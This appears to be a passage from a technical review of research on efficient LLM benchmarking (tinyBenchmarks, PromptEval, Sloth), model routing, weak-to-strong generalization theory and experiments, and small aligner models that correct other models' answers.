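where $\bar Y$ is the share of asked questions the model got right, $\bar p$ is its average predicted chance on the others, and $\hat\lambda$ is the fraction of the benchmark asked. With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, $\hat\lambda$ is only 0.7%. If a model gets 72% of the 100 right and the prediction for the rest is 68%, the estimate is 68.03%. The answers matter almost entirely through the abilities fitted to them, so if the IRT formula describes the new model badly, the estimate is off by nearly the whole error.

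The generalised version, gp-IRT, corrects for this by mixing in the weighted anchor-point score:

$$\hat Z_{\text{gp-IRT}}=\lambda\sum_i w_iY_i+(1-\lambda)\,\hat Z_{\text{p-IRT}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{b^2}{b^2+v}.$$

The anchor-point score has little bias, but its variance $v$ depends on which questions were asked. The p-IRT estimate varies little but may have a bias $b$. The formula for $\lambda$ minimises the expected squared error of the mixture, ignoring the anchor-point score's bias and the p-IRT estimate's variance. For anchor points, the team sets $v$ to a quarter of the variance of a random sample's score. With 100 questions, a true accuracy of 70% and a bias of 2 points, $\lambda$ is 0.43. If the anchor-point score is also 72%, mixing it in raises the estimate from 68.0% to 69.7%.

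The bias for a new model is unknown, so the team estimates it by fitting IRT to half of the earlier models and checking its predictions on the other half. If the new model is unlike all the earlier ones, the estimated bias will probably be too small, and gp-IRT will give the fitted IRT model too much weight.

### The results of 2024

| Benchmark | All questions | Questions asked | Random questions needed to match |
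|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard (six tests) | 29,000 | 600 | 2,400 |
| MMLU | 14,000 | 100 | more than 400 |
| HELM Lite (ten tests) | 10,000 | 1,000 | not reported |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 100 | 200 |

On all four benchmarks, the best methods estimated the full score to within about 2 points on average. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 180 questions were enough to do this. For MMLU, the average error was 1.9 points on models released in the three weeks after those used for fitting, and among 99 randomly chosen models, the estimate was off by more than 4 points for only one, a very weak model. Estimates this accurate can be used to follow a model through training, but not to rank two models a point apart. The team released the reduced tests, and Somerstep and colleagues later used some of them in their weak-to-strong experiments.

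The team also fitted on only the oldest quarter of the models and tested on models up to six months newer, and the errors changed little. But newer models are not necessarily much stronger, and Maia Polo and colleagues warned that a rapid rise in capability could cause larger errors. They recommended refitting the question parameters from time to time.

### Do the estimates hold for stronger models?

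Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this directly. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, in one setting with models drawn at random and in another with the weakest half of the models used for fitting and the strongest 30% for testing. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, repeated the comparison on seven benchmarks. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

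| Method | Zhang: similar models | Zhang: stronger models | Bowyer: similar models | Bowyer: stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| gp-IRT | 2.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Regression | 2.1 | 12.1 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| AIPW | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Zhang and colleagues asked 100 questions per benchmark, while Bowyer and colleagues asked 10% of each benchmark's questions. Both found that gp-IRT is clearly more accurate than a random sample on models similar to those already tested, but less accurate on stronger ones. The 2-point figure from 2024 therefore holds for similar models but not for a new model that outperforms all those already tested. A model's strength seems to matter more than its novelty, since the error of gp-IRT rose only from 1.8 to 2.1 points when Bowyer and colleagues held out a whole family of models, such as Qwen.

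Regression fits a formula that converts a model's answers on the chosen questions directly into a full score. For similar models it doesn't need IRT, and Zhang and colleagues found that it works about as well with randomly chosen questions as with selected ones. But it pulls its predictions towards the scores it was fitted on, and fails badly when a new model scores above them.

AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) starts from a model's average score on a random sample of questions and corrects it in case the sample is unusually easy or hard. To do this, it predicts the new model's answers from earlier models' results. For example, a model might get 75% of the sample right, while the predictions average 75% on the sample but 72% on the remaining questions. The sample was then probably too easy, so the estimate drops to about 72%. If the predictions are useless, their two averages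 will be about equal and the estimate will stay close to the sample score. This makes AIPW safe to use for stronger models, though its advantage there is small.

The two teams mostly agree with the 2024 paper that its methods save questions, but disagree about how many. In the earlier table, random sampling needed about four times as many questions to match gp-IRT on the large benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' averages, it needed twice as many, since 200 random questions and 100 with gp-IRT both gave an error of 2.1 points. Benchmark size may explain part of the difference, because the factor was also two on AlpacaEval, which has 805 questions. Zhang and colleagues also say that a doubled random sample beats every method, even on similar models. Their averages do not quite support this, because regression on the best of 10,000 random sets of 50 questions had an error of 2.7 points, against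 3.3 for 100 random questions.

### Adaptive tests and costly tasks

tinyBenchmarks gives every model the same questions. A hard question reveals little about a weak model, which will almost certainly miss it, and an easy one reveals little about a strong model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, therefore choose each question in light of the answers so far, as some computerised exams do. They use an IRT model with one ability and pick the question with the most Fisher information,

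$$I=a^2\,p\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the model's current chance of getting it right and $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With $a=1$, a question the model has a 50% chance on carries 0.25 units of information, five times as much as one it has a 95% chance on. After each answer, the method updates the ability estimate and chooses again.

Hofmann and colleagues tested adaptive question choice on saved versions of six models in training. With 100 questions, the adaptive test predicted how models rank on a related benchmark slightly better than tinyBenchmarks did. It also produced much smoother training curves. The ups and downs along a curve added up to about 6 times its overall rise, compared with about 30 times for tinyBenchmarks. This is a serious weakness of the fixed set, because monitoring training is one of its intended uses. Maia Polo and colleagues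 had tried an adaptive version and found it more accurate, but it took over five minutes to run. A fixed set also lets developers run all the questions at once. And because Hofmann and colleagues tested models in training, their results don't show whether adaptive choice helps with models stronger than any used for fitting.

Some methods from 2026 are designed to avoid running whole benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* combines IRT with adaptive question selection, using results from 65 models on about 110,000 questions. After a model answers 16 questions, the method predicts its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error just under 7 points. This is far less precise than tinyBenchmarks, but the model has answered no questions from those tasks. The selection rule can also account for the cost of running each question. *You Don't Need to Run Every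 Eval* (2026) predicts missing benchmark scores and uses disagreement among predictors to flag unreliable predictions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses stored answers even when different models answered different questions.

Using fewer tests matters most for agents, because a single task may involve running code or a long exchange. Bowyer and colleagues' closest experiment to this used four sets of Python problems, with 128 attempts at each problem. They chose questions using the chance of success on one attempt and predicted the chance of at least one success in up to 64. Anchor points combined with regression did best for all but the smallest question sets, which suggests that Maia Polo and colleagues' method of choosing questions may be worth keeping even where their scoring method is not. However, these are short programming problems, and agents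 that work for hours can fail in many more ways.

### PromptEval and the effect of wording

Most benchmarks put each question in one fixed template, and small changes to the template can change the score. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Within a single subject, a model's scores with its best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points. The differences shrank when averaged over all subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template, although no template was best for all models.

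An average MMLU subject has about 246 questions, so 100 templates make 24,600 combinations. The team's method, PromptEval, runs as few as 200 of them, spread evenly, which is two questions per template. Two answers alone could only give a template a score of 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval instead pools all the answers in a simple IRT model, in which template $i$ gets question $j$ right with probability

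$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta_i-\beta_j))}.$$

The parameter $\theta_i$ is the quality of the template, and $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the question. In the better versions, $\theta_i$ depends on features of the template's text, so data from one template helps estimate the quality of similar ones. The method then predicts the missing answers, computes a score for each template as p-IRT does, and sorts the scores. The median describes typical performance, the 95th percentile describes what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5th describes what an inexperienced user might get.

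The team measured error by the 1-Wasserstein distance between the true and estimated scores, which here is the average gap between the two lists after sorting each. Every version of PromptEval had much lower error than averaging each template's few answers. The estimated median was accurate with 200 evaluations, but the extremes usually needed more. For all of MMLU, the team reports accurate percentiles using as many evaluations as running the benchmark twice with a single template. In another test, the templates were instructions to a model that judges other models' answers. Changing these instructions altered the ranking of four similar models in 36% of cases.

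The results apply only to the chosen templates. The formula also assumes that a better template helps on every question, so its estimates can be wrong for a template that helps on some questions and hurts on others.

A model can get similar scores with different wordings of a prompt and still answer individual questions inconsistently. Suppose it scores 90% with each of two wordings. If it misses the same questions both times, it answers 90% of them correctly with both wordings, but if it misses entirely different questions, that figure falls to 80%. PromptEval estimates how much the score varies with the wording, so it would not distinguish between these two cases.

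### Sloth: predicting larger models

A developer may want to know how well a large model will do before paying to train it. Scaling laws predict performance from a model's size and the amount of training text, but families of models differ in data and training methods. Fitting a separate law for each family requires several models from each. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, get around this by assuming that a few hidden skills determine the scores on many benchmarks. For family $i$, skill $k$ is

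$$\theta_{ik}=a_{ik}+c_{k1}\log s+c_{k2}\log t+c_{k3}\log s\,\log t ,$$

where $s$ is the number of parameters and $t$ the number of training tokens (pieces of text). All families share the slopes $c$. Only the starting level $a_{ik}$ belongs to the family, and one small model is enough to estimate it. Each benchmark score then depends on a weighted sum of the skills, passed through an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for guessing.

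For example, suppose one skill rises by 0.5 for each unit of $\log s$, and a model with 8 billion parameters scores 55% on a test with four answer options. Increasing the model to 70 billion parameters with the same training text raises the skill by 0.5 × ln(70/8), or about 1.08. The simplest version of the curve then predicts a score of 75%.

The team tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families, including LLaMa 3, Qwen 2 and Yi 1.5. For each test family, they gave Sloth data from only the smallest model and used it to predict the performance of the larger models. Sloth often beat earlier scaling laws. It also did as well as or better than a version that treated every benchmark separately, which supports the idea that benchmarks rely on shared skills. In another test, they left out LLaMa 3 70B and predicted its skills, then its score on a coding test, "with decent accuracy".

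When the team fitted three skills, they interpreted them as reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mostly on model size, and knowledge on both size and training text. The pattern for instruction following disappeared when they fitted four skills. Sloth usually needs at least one model from the family, and its predictions are not guaranteed to hold for models very different from those it was fitted on. It also represents all the effects of later training with $a_{ik}$, which does not change with model size. If such training helps large models more than small ones, Sloth will probably underestimate the large models' scores.

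### Choosing and combining models

Benchmark results can also help in choosing a model. In *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Tal Shnitzer, Yurochkin and colleagues train a predictor for each model that uses the text of a question to estimate whether the model will answer it correctly. For a new task, they pick the model predicted to do best, but they trust the predictors less when the task differs more from the benchmarks used to train them. This is again a problem of distribution shift, because users' questions may be very different from benchmark questions.

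CARROT, a router by Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), predicts both the accuracy and the price of each model for each query, and picks the model with the best trade-off. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of being right and costs 1 cent, and another has an 80% chance and costs 0.1 cents. If a right answer is worth 5 cents, the cheaper model is better (an expected net value of 3.9 cents against 3.5). If it is worth 20 cents, the more expensive one is better (17 cents against 15.9). Somerstep and colleagues proved that this simple approach can learn from data as fast as any router can in the worst case. They also released SPROUT, a dataset of queries with the answers and costs of recent models.

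When no single model is enough, *Fusing Models with Complementary Expertise* (2023), by Hongyi Wang, Maia Polo and colleagues, trains another model to combine the outputs of several models that specialize in different fields. A second version uses less computation by running only some of the specialized models on each input.

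## Weak-to-strong generalization as a transfer-learning problem

Developers align language models with examples and ratings from people. If a model becomes better than people at a task, its supervisors may no longer be able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this problem before it arises by using a weak model in place of the human supervisors and fine-tuning a stronger model on its answers. The stronger model usually outperformed its teacher, although it was trained only to copy the teacher's answers. They measured how much of the performance gap the student recovered, where 0 means that it is no better than the teacher and 1 means that it matches a strong model trained on correct answers. A GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial part of the gap.

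In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo, Yurochkin and colleagues (2024) argue that weak-to-strong generalization succeeds only if the student, a strong model trained by a weaker teacher, performs better than it did before training. This is stricter than requiring the student to beat its teacher, because a student can do that and still get worse. For example, a strong model might score 75% before training and 80% if trained on correct answers. If its teacher scores 60% and it scores 70% after learning from that teacher, it has recovered half the gap between 60% and 80% but lost five points.

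### One concept out of many

In their framework, the source is the unaligned strong model and the target is an aligned version of it, which doesn't exist yet. The strong model is a mixture over latent concepts, and alignment puts all the weight on one of them, $k^*$. The weak model already uses $k^*$ but makes mistakes.

Their running example is teaching a model to talk like a pirate. They told Falcon-7B, a small open model, to answer as a pirate and asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in pirate speech but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The strong model should learn the persona without the errors.

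They replace texts with numbers to make the problem mathematical. Under concept $k$, the answer to a query $x$ is $\beta_k^\top x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A "noisy" weak model uses the right vector $\beta_{k^*}$ but adds more noise, while a "biased" one uses a wrong vector $\beta^w$, whose overlap with the right one is $o=\beta_{k^*}^\top\beta^w$.

In a hypothetical example, a strong model has two concepts, the right one at (1, 0, 0) and a wrong one at (0, 1, 0). It gives the wrong one nine times as much weight, so its average is (0.1, 0.9, 0). The weak teacher is at (0.8, 0, 0.6), and its overlap with the right concept is 0.8. The teacher's error, measured by squared distance from the right concept, is 0.4, and the unmodified strong model's is 1.62.

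### Why weak training keeps the teacher's errors

Weak training fits the strong model to the teacher's answers while holding it near its starting point. If $\eta$ is the strength of that hold, the result is on average a blend, with weight $1/(1+\eta)$ on the teacher and the rest on the original model. Somerstep and colleagues prove (their Proposition 3.2) that the expected error is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon_w^2+\eta^2\epsilon_s^2+\eta\,(1-\alpha_{k^*})(1-o)}{(1+\eta)^2},$$

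where $\epsilon_w^2$ and $\epsilon_s^2$ are the squared biases of the weak and the strong model, and $\alpha_{k^*}$ is the weight the strong model initially gives the right concept. In the example, the best blend is about 87% teacher and 13% original model, and its error is 0.37, hardly better than the teacher's 0.4. More weak answers do not help, because both ingredients are off target. A teacher that is only noisy does less harm, since its errors average out, but the student then needs more data.

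Somerstep and colleagues saw the same thing in practice. GPT-3.5 can list words that rhyme with "instruct", but after they fine-tuned it on Falcon's pirate-style answers, it greeted the user as a pirate, promised to do some instructing, and gave no rhymes.

### Refinement

The solution depends on the convex hull of the strong model's concepts. If the strong model already has the right concept, the target lies in this hull, while much of the teacher's error points outside it. In the example, the hull is the line segment between the two concepts, and the point on it closest to the teacher is (0.9, 0.1, 0), with an error of only 0.02.

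Nobody can read off the concepts inside a language model, so refinement approaches the hull through prompting:

1. Set aside a few of the weak model's questions and answers as examples.
2. Show them to the untouched strong model, add a new question, and record its answer.
3. Do this for all the remaining questions, then fine-tune the strong model on the new answers.

Given Falcon's answers to other questions as examples, GPT-3.5 replied in pirate speech that Paul Newman had played Billy the Kid. Somerstep and colleagues explain this as implicit Bayesian inference. If the odds start at 9 to 1 against the pirate persona and each example is twice as likely to come from a pirate as from an ordinary assistant, five examples move the odds to 32 to 9 in favour, and ten to more than 100 to 1. An example that names the wrong actor weakens the inference little, because the answer still sounds like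 a pirate's.

Their Theorem 4.3 bounds the error after refinement:

$$\text{error}\ \lesssim\ \frac{d\sigma^2}{n_{\text{re}}}+\sum_{k\ne k^*}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\,e^{-n\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{o^2}{36\sigma^2}\ \text{ for a biased teacher.}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query, $n_{\text{re}}$ is the number of refined answers, and $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second is the error from choosing the wrong concept. With odds of 9 to 1 against the right concept, an overlap of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.1, the second term equals $9e^{-0.178n}$, which is about 1.5 at 10 examples and 0.001 at 50. A teacher with half the overlap needs four times as many examples. For a noisy teacher with extra variance $\sigma'^2$, the rate is $1/16(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2)$.

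The bound holds only up to constants, so these figures show how fast the error falls, but not how large it is. We can also infer little from them about the team's own experiments, which used two to five examples per prompt. Real personas are probably easier to recognise than the theorem assumes.

The assumptions are strong. The concepts must be orthonormal, meaning unrelated to each other and equal in size, and the teacher's errors must not point towards a wrong concept. The strong model must also treat the examples as independent. Somerstep and colleagues drop the independence requirement in an appendix, but there they prove only that the refined answer becomes right in the limit. Most importantly, the target must lie within what the strong model can already do, because refinement can only bring out abilities the model already has.

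### Personas, mathematics and analogies

Somerstep and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini as strong models and small versions of Falcon, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma as teachers. In the persona task, the team trained the strong models on general questions, then tested them on the 100-question versions of TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval from tinyBenchmarks without telling them to talk like a pirate. GPT-4o graded each answer's content and style from 1 to 10 ten times, and the team averaged the grades. Training on the teachers' answers lowered the content scores substantially, and more so with worse teachers. Refinement kept the content scores close to or above the strong model's scores before this training.

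They also compared refinement with stand-ins for two of OpenAI's improvements on weak training. In bootstrapping, the weak model trains GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's auxiliary loss reduces the teacher's influence where the teacher is unsure. The team had no access to GPT weights, so they imitated it by giving each training question two answers, one from the teacher and one from the strong model. The scores for GPT-4o-mini were:

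| Method | TruthfulQA content (Llama 2 7B teacher) | TruthfulQA style (Llama 2 7B teacher) | AlpacaEval content (average of four teachers) | AlpacaEval style (average of four teachers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 | 8.17 | 5.70 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.79 | 8.42 | 5.24 | 6.98 |
| Stand-in for auxiliary loss | 7.92 | 2.38 | 8.15 | 2.79 |

Refinement gives the best balance, though it transfers less of the style than bootstrapping. The last row is weak evidence about OpenAI's actual method, because half the training answers contained no pirate speech.

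In the mathematics task, the team first trained the weak models on correct solutions to word problems from GSM8K and MATH. GPT-4o checked the reasoning and the final answer. Weak training never improved GPT-3.5-Turbo and often made it much worse, while refinement improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement beat weak training, but the gains were "limited". Somerstep and colleagues suggest that stronger models may need more sophisticated methods. In a third task, explaining science through analogies, refinement again taught the style without the loss of accuracy that weak training caused.

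In a smaller experiment, the weak answers were biographies of women in male-dominated jobs, with factual errors added. When the team asked the strong model to infer the values behind these answers, it inferred harmful ones, because the errors belittled the women's achievements. The team then asked it only to improve each answer. With this change, GPT-4o-mini scored 8.77 for accuracy, compared with 8.76 before training and 6.81 after training on the weak answers, and 98% of its stories were about women, up from 92%. Refinement therefore depends on how the strong model interprets what its supervisors want, which mistakes in the examples can distort.

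### Theories in which weak training works

Three other groups published theories in 2024 in which weak training does help. They disagree with Somerstep and colleagues mainly about whether the student can reproduce its teacher's mistakes.

Moses Charikar and colleagues assume that training picks the student from a convex set of functions. If the target is in the set and copying a teacher's error would take the student outside it, the student cannot copy that error and ends up closer to the target than the teacher is. This is the same projection that cut the error from 0.4 to 0.02 in the earlier example, but here ordinary weak training performs it. Somerstep and colleagues instead assume that weak training can move the student anywhere, including to the teacher's wrong answers.

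Hunter Lang and colleagues assume that the strong model behaves well across neighbourhoods of similar inputs. A student that treats neighbours alike can correct a teacher's isolated error if the teacher labelled most of the neighbouring inputs correctly. This suits classification, where examples fall into separate groups, better than the continuous outputs in Somerstep and colleagues' model. David Wu and Anant Sahai study data that varies mostly along a few directions. Their student fits every wrong label, but the effect of those labels is spread so thinly over the other directions that it hardly changes predictions on new inputs. In 2025, Yihao Xue and colleagues added a fourth account, which relates success to the two models' internal representations.

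Which assumption holds probably depends on the task and on how long training lasts. Burns and colleagues had to stop training early to keep students from overfitting to their teachers, as Awano and Suzuki (2026) note in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Large models can evidently learn their teachers' mistakes, but they may learn the useful part of the supervision first.

### The error that refinement leaves

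In August 2025 Somerstep and colleagues turned the same scrutiny on refinement. They replaced the straight-line concepts with a more general mixture and proved that refined answers keep the strong model's components but give concept $k$ the weight

$$\hat q(k\mid x)=\sum_{k'}q(k'\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,k').$$

Here $q(k'\mid x)$ is the weight the aligned model should give concept $k'$, and $P(k\mid x,k')$ is the chance that the strong model infers $k$ from examples of $k'$. If the strong model recognises the pirate persona 90% of the time, a tenth of the refined answers will be in another voice, and refining a million questions instead of a thousand does not change that share. This is compatible with the 2024 theorem, in which the error vanishes as the number of examples in each prompt grows, because the later result keeps that number fixed and adds questions.

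They then asked whether any method could do better, and described an idealised one that identifies the concepts first. It fits one mixture to the strong model's outputs to find what each concept looks like, and another to the weak model's outputs to find how often the aligned model should use each concept. It then matches the concepts across the two mixtures and combines the strong model's concepts with the weak model's proportions. The weak model's errors don't carry over, because the method uses only its proportions.

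The procedure works if different concepts always produce distinguishable data, and if the teacher's version of each concept is closer to its proper match than to any other. Even then, the guaranteed error can fall very slowly as data is added. In the regression case, cutting it tenfold takes a hundred million times as much data. At the fastest rate Somerstep and colleagues mention, which needs other conditions, it takes a hundred times as much. They present the procedure as a sign that better methods may exist, and accept that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematics.

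They tried a simple version on personas. They sampled answers from a source model that mixed a desired and an undesired persona, clustered them, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the cluster most similar to the weak answers. The student fully learned the desired persona and kept its accuracy. Refinement also kept the accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. The test was easy because the two personas were very different and the source already produced the desired one. Clustering cannot find a behaviour that never appears in the samples.

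On GSM8K, refinement of GPT-3.5-Turbo worked better than weak training but worse than training on GPT-4o's answers. The gap between refinement and training on GPT-4o's answers overstates how much refinement loses because of wrong concepts, since GPT-4o is more capable and its answers may contain reasoning that GPT-3.5-Turbo lacks.

### Theory and experiments from 2026

Newer theory supports the idea that weak supervision brings out what a model already knows. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified network that a student starting from random weights fails even with correct labels. A student that pre-training has placed near the solution improves on its teacher, then levels off at an error set by the teacher's bias. The paper also reports tests on hundreds of saved versions of the Pythia and OLMo models, in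 which weak-to-strong generalization appeared abruptly as pre-training progressed. These results fit both sides of the earlier dispute, because a student trained on weak labels can beat its teacher and still have an error that more training does not remove.

Awano and Suzuki proved that a student can learn its teacher's speciality and keep its own other skills, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can erase skills that resemble the new one. Their student starts with a rough idea of where the solution lies, and trains on inputs it generates and the teacher scores, rather than on the teacher's written answers. They tested this only on synthetic data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier theories give the student some structural advantage. It instead starts with a teacher and student that choose from the same set of functions, and examines how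 the number of teacher-labelled examples affects the outcome.

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) trains the student by reinforcement learning against an automatic checker, and uses the weak teacher only to strengthen updates that the checker supports. On mathematics, logic, code and visual tool use, the students did better than under existing methods, with fewer updates. But the method needs a checker, and humans supervising a more capable model may not have one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that success with scarce data or noisy rewards depended largely on the model's state before reinforcement learning. Models whose written reasoning did not support their answers tended to memorise, and fine-tuning on explicit reasoning helped them generalise.

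In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to train a 4-billion-parameter one to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% after five more days. The agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

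One of the agents' methods resembles refinement. It takes the strong model's own judgement as a prior, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong, and combines the two by Bayes' rule into new labels. It recovered 78% of the gap on the small models. When Wen and colleagues tried it on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They attribute this to the weak preferences they got from the base model and suspect that better questioning would help. In terms of Somerstep and colleagues' theory, the model may have the knowledge, but the prompt did not bring it out.

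### Aligners: correcting answers afterwards

Yurochkin also worked on a method that leaves the strong model unchanged. In *Aligners*, Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) train a small model, called an aligner, that takes a question and any language model's answer and writes a corrected answer. The aligner usually rewrites the answers of a larger model, whereas refinement uses a strong model to rewrite a weak model's answers. A developer can train an aligner once and use it with many models.

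The team assumes that an answer consists of content, which is hard to learn, and style, which is simple, so an aligner has to learn only the change in style. A second small model, an inspector based on BERT, scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the aligner is used only if the score is below 0.5. The team built one aligner-inspector pair each for ethics, factuality and helpfulness, and applied the pairs in turn, starting with the criterion that had the lowest average score.

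All the training data is synthetic. Falcon-40B received a few principles, such as using polite language, and five worked examples, each with a bad answer, a critique and a better answer. For each criterion, it then produced over 100,000 questions, each with a bad answer and a corrected one. The aligner learns to write the corrected answer, and the inspector learns to tell the two answers apart.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the corrected versions of Llama-2-70B's answers. The aligners that corrected them were built on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. BeaverTails is an outside set of safety questions, and the team used four relevant categories from it.

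| Corrected answers compared with | Synthetic questions | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, uncorrected | 83% | 80% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 67% | 72% |
| Llama-2-70B with Ji and colleagues' aligner | 65% | 39% |

The small aligners beat a chat model whose alignment required a lot of human annotation. On BeaverTails, they lost to a 7-billion-parameter aligner by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, who used data curated by people and GPT-4. BeaverTails is the fairer test because the synthetic questions came from the same process as the small aligners' training data.

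Factuality was the weakest criterion. Used alone, the Phi-2 factuality aligner won only 52% of comparisons with uncorrected Llama-2-70B. One built on the older GPT-2 Large won 44%, so the latter made answers worse more often than better. The split into content and style would predict this, because a small model can be trained to change an answer's tone but cannot correct errors about facts it has not learned. Ngweta and colleagues say that fixing invented facts may need more powerful aligners. In a simulation, they also found that when two criteria conflict, applying the aligners in turn may never satisfy both.
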